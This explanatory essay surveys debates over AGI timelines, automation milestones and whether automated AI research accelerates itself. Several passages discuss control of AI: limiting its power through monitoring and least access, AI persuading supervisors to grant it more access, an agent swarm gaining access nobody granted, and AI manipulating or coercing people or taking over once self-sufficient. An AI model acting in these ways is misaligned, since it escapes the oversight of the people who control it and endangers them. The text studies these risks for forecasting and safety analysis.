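Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither the United States nor China could keep AGI to itself for long. They are responding to the common claim that the two countries are racing for AGI because the first to build it would dominate the world. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and a government cannot keep secrets among so many. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, surprised analysts that year because they had underestimated how quickly capabilities spread.

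Narayanan and Kapoor think that a country gains more from using AI well than from inventing it. They cite Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how general-purpose technologies affect competition between great powers. By their account, he has shown that the economic benefits depend much more on how effectively companies and governments use inventions, including those from abroad, than on who invents them. They think America's real advantage is its wider use of digital systems and cloud computing and its better-trained workforce. They therefore want governments to promote the use of AI rather than fund a "Manhattan Project for AGI". They also see little value in restricting chip exports to China, since a few months' lead hardly matters when adoption takes decades.

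A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI sped up its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman AI researcher would make AI research 25 times faster. At that speed, a company would do more than 12 years of ordinary research in six months. A rival six months behind might then be much further behind in capability, at least until it automated its own research. So the argument that being first brings little advantage depends partly on whether AI can speed up AI research.

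### Capability and power

Slow adoption would delay AI's economic benefits but might not prevent a catastrophe, since one system might be enough to cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor instead base their argument about catastrophe on the difference between capability and power. Capability is a system's ability to do specified tasks correctly. Power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do.

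Narayanan and Kapoor think that Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" confuses capability with power. Proving unsolved theorems and writing excellent novels are capabilities, but ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions also require someone to grant the system access. A system could have every capability on Amodei's list and still be a tool that people consult. They make a similar point about humans, who differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have far more power because of their knowledge and technology.

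On this account, AI escapes human control by first gaining power as its capability grows and then using that power against people's interests. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep AI from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals that people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on limiting AI's power. They prefer methods from computer security and engineering, such as giving a system only the access that its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety limit. They don't propose that people approve every action, because supervisors would soon tire and approve everything.

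This plan assumes that AI will not become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters most for control. If AI could talk its supervisors into giving it more access, they would no longer be free to withhold power, as the argument requires.

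Competition is a more immediate problem. A company that lets its AI act without waiting for human checks can work faster and charge less than one that requires them. Each company therefore has a reason to give AI power, even if people as a whole might prefer to withhold it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that races to cut corners on safety are old and common. They happened in the American steamboat, meatpacking and mining industries, because companies could leave workers and customers to bear the cost of accidents. The races ended once regulation forced the companies to pay. In self-driving cars, they argue, the safer companies have done better. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect countries to race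 less than companies, because a country that deploys unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself.

Four car companies (the other is Tesla, whose case Narayanan and Kapoor consider undecided) are a small sample, and driverless cars were unusually easy to regulate. When one hits someone, everyone knows which company to blame, and a regulator can take away its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, researchers still cannot agree on how much harm these do, and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Their reply to the objection therefore works where people can trace harm to its source and regulators can act before it becomes irreversible. It is much less reassuring about an AI agent that makes thousands of small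 decisions inside a company.

The distinction also becomes less clear in computer security, because a system good at finding software weaknesses can gain access that nobody granted it. OpenAI's swarm of agents did something like this in the 2026 incident that worried Amodei. Narayanan and Kapoor would respond by strengthening the systems under attack, and they point out that defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses first. That may work, but safety then depends on defenders staying ahead as well as on how much power people choose to grant AI.

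### Why AGI might be recognisable only afterwards

Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning to explain why nobody can agree on a definition of AGI. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but they need to define it by properties of the system, which are only loosely connected to those effects.

OpenAI's definition of AGI, based on economically valuable work, concerns AI's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI that met it would matter enormously, but they think the definition describes the state of the world, and that testing for it in a laboratory would be a "category error". For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They say society should not and will not allow this, so AI could not do the whole job however capable it was. Under this kind of definition, people could identify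 AGI only in retrospect, after it had spread through the economy.

Definitions based on test scores avoid the delay, but developers can train systems to do well on a test without making them useful. Definitions that require human-like understanding are hard to apply because nobody knows how to reliably observe such understanding. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform society long before it resembles a person in every respect.

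The example of the medical researcher is persuasive about jobs that depend on legal permission, but less so about work that a company can do on its own computers. An AI company could measure how much AI speeds up its research without anyone outside having to change a law or a habit first. This is one reason forecasters who focus on AI research can define their milestones more precisely than those who forecast AGI.

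### Sudden jumps in past technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a few historical examples, chosen because they resemble AI. The research group AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps across many technologies and reported its main findings in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020). Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, was one of its four main authors.

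The researchers measured a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. If a new invention now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. They called jumps of at least 100 years "large" and judged a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the jump departed from it.

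They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of those were also robust. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 trends. Some well-known inventions produced no jump of even ten years on the measures examined.

| Development | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
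| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 years |
| Penicillin | Deaths from syphilis in the United States | None above 10 years |
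| AlexNet, an image-recognition system, 2012 | Errors in labelling images | None above 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Rating of the best program | None above 10 years |

The average trend had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 2% over 20 years. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps. Grace (2020), another main author, nevertheless concluded in her summary, *Discontinuous progress in history*, that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

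The kinds of trend that jumped give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. The 16 trends about a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each. The other 22 averaged 0.7, and many of them were closer to what people want from a technology, such as effective treatment for a disease. Nuclear weapons made a huge jump in energy per weight but were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. They still transformed world politics, so even a measure of value for money can miss the most important effects.

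Some of the jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic travel until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were several times faster than ships, so the record for crossing speed jumped. AI could behave similarly if one weakness, such as poor memory, kept it out of a job while its other skills went far beyond human level. Fixing the weakness would then change that job suddenly.

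AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written before the study was complete, gives reasons to doubt that AGI would bring sudden change. If crossing a threshold is valuable, companies will spend heavily to cross it early, and the cost will offset some of the gain. People can also use machines for the parts of a job that machines do well, as drivers use computers to navigate, so the benefits arrive before machines can do the whole job. And because people vary in skill, AI would overtake them gradually. These arguments are reasonable, but the last is weaker if AI improves quickly, since it might pass through the whole human range in a short time.

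The study has more serious limits as evidence about AGI. Only two of its trends concerned AI, and both involved narrow tasks. It also measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. That standard is very demanding in a fast-moving field like AI, where three years of progress arriving overnight could matter a great deal but would not count.

An intelligence explosion would not necessarily involve a jump. In Davidson's model, progress is continuous but gets steeper, which the AI Impacts study would count as a change in the growth rate. Sharp changes of this kind were fairly common, occurring in 15 of the 38 trends. The low base rate of jumps is therefore a good reason to doubt that one invention will suddenly produce AGI, but it is weak evidence about how long takeoff would last. AI Impacts considered self-improving AI but argued that feedback loops are common and rarely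 come to dominate. It said that mathematical models predicting very fast growth could change its view. Davidson and the AI Futures Project have since built such models, although many of their inputs are guesses.

### What they concede about self-improving AI

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence. They expect products and their adoption to move at human speed, however fast research goes. They also think automation may not remove some research bottlenecks, including the cost of computing, the need to collect data from people, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas.

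*AGI is not a milestone* acknowledges that this view could be wrong. Recursive self-improvement might be possible and might speed up research without limit, with "some discontinuities in impact" even if AI spread slowly through the economy. The paper therefore calls for early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. It argues that there is still no reason to watch for AGI, because AI could reach AGI while being far from self-improvement, or the other way round.

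With this concession, Narayanan and Kapoor accept the AI Futures Project's choice of milestone. The concession is hard to reconcile with the claim in the essay's subtitle that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. However, they do not accept that faster research would quickly transform the world. In their guide, they say that they rarely discuss self-improvement because a system cannot overcome external limits by improving its own design.

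The guide also says that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. Someone who expects businesses to adopt AI slowly but doubts that AI companies can control what they build could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs and with Lifland about danger.

Their treatment of self-improvement has changed since then. In September 2025 they said their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and thought that researchers were "nowhere close" to this. Only a footnote admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. Two months later, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), a joint statement with the forecasters behind AI 2027, called for preventing self-improvement that nobody monitors. By July 2026 Narayanan had made the footnote's caveat a condition of the main claim,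 telling an audience in Seoul that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement.

He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He said a company that claimed self-improvement might only have automated the testing of many small changes to a model, which would be far from replacing the creativity of AI researchers worldwide. He thought self-improvement might soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because a computer can check for those gains. He did not expect it to do the same for AI's creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. Better software also would not remove the need for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients.

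Narayanan and Kapoor have also begun to look for thresholds of their own. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a system that detects when agents become capable of transforming particular fields. They say that crossing such a threshold is necessary for transforming a field but not always sufficient. A law firm, for example, might have AI that could do most of its work and still need years to change how it trains lawyers, charges clients and takes responsibility for mistakes.

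## The view that other milestones matter more than AGI

Some researchers agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AGI is the wrong thing to watch for, but expect other thresholds to matter a great deal. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, wants to know when AI could operate without people, first in research and then in the factories, mines and power stations that keep it running. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the pace of change will depend on how much of the economy's ordinary work AI can take over.

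### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra measures automation by what would happen to a sector's output if everyone working in it stopped. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she points out that output would fall to zero in every major sector, as has always been the case. Farming depends heavily on machinery, and yields would probably drop by well over 90% if farmers had to work like medieval peasants. But tractors and harvesters cannot farm by themselves, so without farmers yields would drop by 100%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because farmers and machines make each other more productive.

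She defines three levels that a sector could reach:

- adequacy, when machines could produce something without people, even if output collapsed to a tiny fraction of what it was;
- parity, when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people;
- supremacy, when output would rise if the people left.

AI has not reached adequacy in farming, but in chess it is well past parity and has reached supremacy. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use a computer alone. A person paired with a computer can still draw against another computer, but only by accepting every move their computer suggests, so the person adds cost without improving the play.

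Parity depends on how much people rely on their machines as well as on what the machines can do alone. Suppose farm machinery could grow a tenth of today's crops unaided. Losing the farmers would then cut yields by 90%, and losing the machinery would cut them by more, so farming would have reached parity even though the machines alone could not feed most people. AI research is different because researchers could still get a lot done without AI. If AI nearly doubles the pace of progress, as METR found at Anthropic in November, taking it away would cut the pace by almost half. AI working alone would have to sustain more than about half the present pace to reach parity.

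Cotra's definition of full automation of AI research is somewhat stricter than parity. It requires that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a figure she calls arbitrary. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a comparison closer to parity, but only for coding. Its Automated Coder arrives when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Such details matter more as the milestone gets closer. According to Cotra, someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast by changing the definition.

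### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra expects two sectors, AI research and AI production, to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers chips, the factories ("fabs") that make them, the makers of the fabs' equipment, power stations and everything else needed to build and run AI. Applying the three levels to both sectors gives six milestones.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
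| Adequacy | Without human researchers, AI would still make some progress | Without people, machines would still produce some chips and the power to run them |
| Parity | Losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people | Losing the AI and robots would cut output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Research would go faster without people | The whole supply chain would produce more without people |

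She thinks AI has probably not reached adequacy in research. If a company replaced all its researchers with huge teams of AI agents, she would expect the agents to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks. But she is not certain, because agents can already work for long periods, give instructions to other agents and leave notes for them. Tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field a little over some years.

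Whether the agents would get stuck depends partly on whether they can break long projects into short ones. Cotra explained in Planned Obsolescence in March 2026 that people cannot usefully divide an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the last, but they routinely divide a month's work among several programmers. If nearly all long projects can be divided this way, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size going, with some agents managing the others. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. She gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026 and thought it much more likely over the following three to five years.

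Her best guess is that AI will reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, for a total of about five years. As in AI 2027, the last step is short because automated research is supposed to speed itself up. At parity, there would in effect be millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands.

Cotra expects the resulting AI to need far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, run mines and make chips. She thinks reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes the common inference that superintelligence in every field would arrive soon after AI research is automated. Production is a hard case for that inference because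 AI can learn how a particular furnace wears out only as quickly as the wear occurs.

At the extreme milestone of supremacy in production, AI would do better without human help at any physical task whose success an outsider could check, such as launching a rocket, mining ore or blowing something up. Every country would depend on a fully automated military, and Planned Obsolescence says that AI systems could then easily take over the world if they wanted to. A government that waited for this milestone would be too late, so Cotra focuses more on an earlier one.

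### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" to replace "AGI", which she tries to avoid because it "practically begs to be watered down". She means a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. This is close to adequacy in AI production, but it also requires that the population can keep growing.

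The AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. They could make some extra copies of themselves by using their existing chips more efficiently, but only up to a limit. After that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new buildings and power stations. They would also have to find substitutes as materials ran short and protect themselves from dangers such as solar storms. Cotra thinks a population like this might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

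Unlike most definitions of AGI, self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as capability. AI that could build and repair power stations might still not be self-sufficient if people were doing that work, because without them it might not build enough robots before the electricity failed. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects companies to automate the AI supply chain within a couple of years of being able to, since the industry is lightly regulated and eager to use new technology, and AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption comes mostly from other kinds of business, such as hospitals and driverless taxis. Cotra's argument is strongest for chip design, which AI companies often do themselves, and weaker for mines and electricity grids, which have local regulators and many other customers.

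Self-sufficiency matters to Cotra because AI with goals contrary to people's interests might kill everyone. Before this milestone, an AI that did so would also destroy itself. It would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, and those who run the chip factories and power stations could threaten to withhold their work. Cotra writes about takeover rather than bargaining, but her argument implies that people would lose this bargaining power once AI no longer needed their work.

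They could lose much of it sooner. Cotra warns that AI might control the world while still depending on people for some physical tasks, and might manipulate or coerce them into building what it lacks. She therefore wants companies to adopt safety measures before AI becomes self-sufficient. It may be more useful to track how many people AI still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If that number fell to a few hundred, an AI could rely on that many willing or frightened helpers, and everyone else's refusal to cooperate would make no difference.

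### Lee's objections

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written extensively about robots and self-driving cars, thinks Cotra's forecast is far too early. They debated it in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never arrives.

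His main reason is that physical technologies spread slowly even after they work. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where Starship was using small wheeled robots to deliver lunches. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He doubts that the hardware needed any major breakthrough, and suspects that repairs, the human labour of looking after the robots and thin profits held them back.

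Humanoid robots have further to go. The human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A human body can work for decades, while Lee imagines a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable robots.

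Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which are not very useful mainly because they have bad "brains". If so, better AI would make existing designs useful, and the remaining question would be how many robots AI needs. If companies made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. That could be enough for Cotra, who thinks a self-sufficient population would need millions of bodies, but it is only a tenth of Lee's lower figure. The robots would also have to last, because if they wore out in weeks, most of the factories' output would go to replacing them.

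Lee also thinks that automating most of a job will usually be cheaper than automating all of it. For example, a company can bolt a simple robot to the factory floor and pay someone to bring it parts. That person may do only 1% of the original work, but the robot can't keep working without them. Such jobs are scattered around the world, in mines, in forests and up telephone poles. Cotra and Lee discuss a halfway stage in which AI runs everything and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency but would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough.

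This is Lee's most persuasive argument, because self-sufficiency requires AIs to do all essential work. A company that automates 99% of its work has done very well, but an AI population that cannot do the last 1% will eventually fail if that work is essential. Cotra herself calls the milestone "pretty late" and expects weaker versions of it to be more relevant to policy.

Another difficulty is tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, since automating the specialists' work would be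 profitable, and that AI may become good enough at experimenting to work out the rest. Her first answer assumes that AI takes over while the specialists are still there to learn from, which is more likely than the sudden disappearance Lee imagines, but it does not cover jobs that nobody thought worth automating.

Lee questions the profits too. Replacing a fab's workers would save their salaries, but he isn't sure it would make the machines run much faster, and he assumes most of the routine work is already automated. Cotra expects the profit to come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can readily supply, and countries that try to build their own fabs lack trained workers. Lee accepts that more fabs would be profitable but suspects that the specialists' unwritten knowledge is the real obstacle. If he is right, high demand for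 chips gives companies a reason to capture that knowledge but doesn't make it easier to capture.

Cotra's argument does not rely entirely on robots. She thinks a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which could let it bypass much of today's industry. Lee concedes that a clever enough AI would probably think of something, but says that whatever it thought of might take decades to develop. Their disagreement about dates is therefore partly about how quickly superintelligence could invent new technology, and the slow spread of delivery robots provides little evidence about that.

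Cotra and Lee agree more about what to watch over the next few years. Both would look at how many humanoid robots companies make and how good the robots' hands are, and Lee would especially watch their cost and ease of repair. If robotics advances quickly but companies buy few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. Cotra would count any automation in the AI supply chain as progress, including specialised machines.

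### Broad automation

Cotra expects AI to master research before most other work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Erdil and Barnett, argues instead that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers, and that those jobs will remain the main source of its economic value even after it can do research.

Their first argument is that research contributes less to growth than people assume. US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett estimate that private and public research and development (R&D) accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of known methods. Capital investment also receives more money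 than private R&D, about $5 trillion a year compared with $1 trillion.

Companies that own capable AI would earn more by using it for ordinary work than for research. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect they attribute to 1% more R&D. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. In addition, much of the benefit of research goes to people who didn't pay for it.

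Today, a growing economy can build more machines but cannot manufacture more workers. If AI could do most jobs, companies could invest their profits in chips and robots that do the work of additional people, and the income from that work would pay for still more chips and robots. Erdil and Barnett think this process, which they call a "general automation explosion", could make the economy grow ten or more times faster than it does today. No single invention would start it, and its speed would depend on how widely companies used AI and how fast they could build the equipment.

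Erdil and Barnett's estimate of the value of research is open to doubt, because companies often buy new equipment when someone has invented something better, so part of the growth credited to capital would not have happened without research. They acknowledge that the data may understate the effects of R&D. But they reply that even if research caused all the growth that capital and labour cannot explain, by published estimates it would still be only about half as important to output as labour.

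Erdil and Barnett expect several disruptive waves of automation before AI transforms science. They took 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that AI could do only six of them through abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important, it could do just one. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. They argue that AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs. They conclude that governments should not plan on public opinion staying as it is until AI transforms science.

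Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who work almost entirely on computers. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives much the same reasons as Kokotajlo and Lifland to expect early automation of AI research. It adds that few regulations protect AI researchers' jobs, and that mistakes matter less in research than in surgery because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic supports this reply, although helping researchers work faster is still far from replacing them.

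According to the same reply, broad automation might add more to economic growth, but research would matter more strategically. A country that automated only AI, chip design and weapons research might gain a great deal of power but little income. Even if most of AI's revenue came from office work, research could determine how quickly AI improved, just as a drug company earns its money by selling pills but depends on its laboratories for the rate at which it produces new treatments. To rule this out, Erdil and Barnett must also claim that AI progress will depend mainly on adding computing power. They doubt that automated researchers could get far without more chips for their experiments.

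Neither appears to have withdrawn the argument since. Both moved to Mechanize, which Fortune describes as a start-up aiming to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in broad automation. In October 2025, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) went further and called the full automation of labour both inevitable and desirable. It argued that AI able to replace workers will outcompete AI that only helps them, because a person with a better vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand. The essay, which ends with an advertisement for jobs at Mechanize, does not revisit whether research or ordinary work comes first.

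Erdil and Barnett agree on how AI will change the economy but not on when. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median for when annual growth in the United States will exceed 5% is between 2055 and 2060, while Barnett's is between 2035 and 2040. Erdil gives more weight to how badly AI still handles routine physical tasks and common sense.

### Mechanisms that are hard to observe

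Unlike "AGI", each of these proposals specifies a mechanism, as Toner recommends. Lee could therefore argue with Cotra about robot hands and repair costs instead of definitions.

It would still be hard to tell when AI had crossed one of these thresholds. No company would hand its research over to AI that was only just adequate, since people would do the work far better, so AI could become adequate without anyone noticing. A company could learn something by leaving agents alone with a real research project for a month, but nobody can run that experiment on the electricity grid. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work in the AI supply chain and nobody knows whether the few remaining people are irreplaceable.

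Broad automation has no single moment of arrival, and it also changes the work that people would use to measure it. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, written when GPT-4 was new, gives the example of the lists of requested fixes that many software projects publish. The share of these requests that AI can complete is an unreliable measure of its ability, because once AI can handle a kind of request, people will use it to clear those requests from the list, leaving only those it cannot do. One remedy is to count how many completed fixes AI made without help, though this measures what AI in general has done and cannot test a new model.

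To measure self-sufficiency, Cotra wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain, record which tasks people still do, and track how many people the chain needs each year. Without that data, her figure of tens of millions of people is a guess.

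## Whether automated AI research speeds itself up

AI companies keep records of their code, experiments and test scores, so AI's part in research is easier to measure than its part in mining or chip-making. METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but this does not show whether progress will keep accelerating. That happens only if each improvement brings the next one sooner, and an assistant that makes research twice as fast this year might still only make it twice as fast next year.

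### Why the last tasks look like a threshold

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. AI then makes a share *f* of the work instant, while people do the rest at their old speed. The project now takes 100 × (1 − *f*) days, so the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − *f*). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Automating 80% of the work cuts the project to 20 days, making it five times faster. At 95% it takes five days (20 times faster), and at 99% it takes one day (100 times faster).

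Going from 95% to 99% automation multiplies the speed by five, as much as automating the first 80% did. At 100% the formula gives no limit. A company could therefore automate most of its research, see only a moderate change, and then speed up enormously when AI learned the last few tasks.

This threshold is much less sharp if AI's share of the work takes time. If AI does its tasks ten times as fast as people, the project goes 3.6 times faster when 80% of the work is automated, 6.9 times at 95%, 9.2 times at 99% and 10 times at 100%. Automating the last tasks matters most to a company with enough computing power to do everything else almost instantly.

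Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As its model Claude wrote more of the code, human review became the constraint. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor estimate of *f*. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive, rather than ten times, if AI wrote 90% of their code. One reason is that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

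The 1/(1 − *f*) limit can also be too low, because it assumes that doing more of one task never makes up for doing less of another. A team that cannot interpret results any faster might still learn more by running better-designed experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows for some of this substitution. Under its central estimate of how much substitution is possible, the limit at 80% automation is about 62 times rather than five, though only if AI labour is unlimited.

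### When the loop accelerates

Economists have a standard model of how research effort improves a technology. Applied to AI software, it has one equation:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is software efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β is positive and the number of human researchers is fixed, growth slows as *A* rises.

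Full automation changes this because better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). As software improves, the growth rate rises if the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are above 1 and falls if they are below 1.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes 12 months. The later doublings then take the following times, in months:

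| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Third doubling | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 |
| Fourth doubling | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Total time to reach 16 times the starting efficiency | 39 | 48 | 60 |

The difference builds up slowly, so an observer might need years to tell which column describes the real world. If the pattern at *r* = 1.2 continued forever, the doublings would become so short that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Real software would reach some limit first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite in this way. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the more modest case in which AI can speed up its own progress without more staff or chips.

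A burst of progress is possible even if *r* is below 1, because automation could suddenly add a large amount of research labour. If the first doubling took one month instead of 12, then at *r* = 0.8 ten doublings would take about 20 months. Software would become about 1,000 times as efficient before the slowdown mattered much. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought think there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

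AGI does not appear in the equation. A system could meet every definition of AGI while *r* was 0.8, and its research would gradually slow unless the company added chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When this number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. AI need not reach any particular level of capability for the number to exceed 1. This could happen before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress could also be rapid without it.

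### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate *r* from the period when people did the research, because nobody can yet measure it in fully automated research. If software efficiency and research effort both grew steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07.

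Others have applied similar reasoning to different kinds of software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied computer chess in 2024. A year later Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, studied language models and image recognition. Tadepalli collected these estimates alongside his own:

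| Estimate by | Kind of software | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
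| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | (none) | 1 to 4 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because companies were rapidly adding chips for experiments as well as hiring people, and crediting all the progress to the people overstates their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues count the chips as part of research effort and get a value of about 1. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the debate relies on weak data and badly specified models, and the evidence for accelerating returns is suggestive but highly uncertain.

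The standard model also treats research labour as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

He therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a company gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks, so raising it is like adding AI researchers. In his model, an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks without gaining extra labour.

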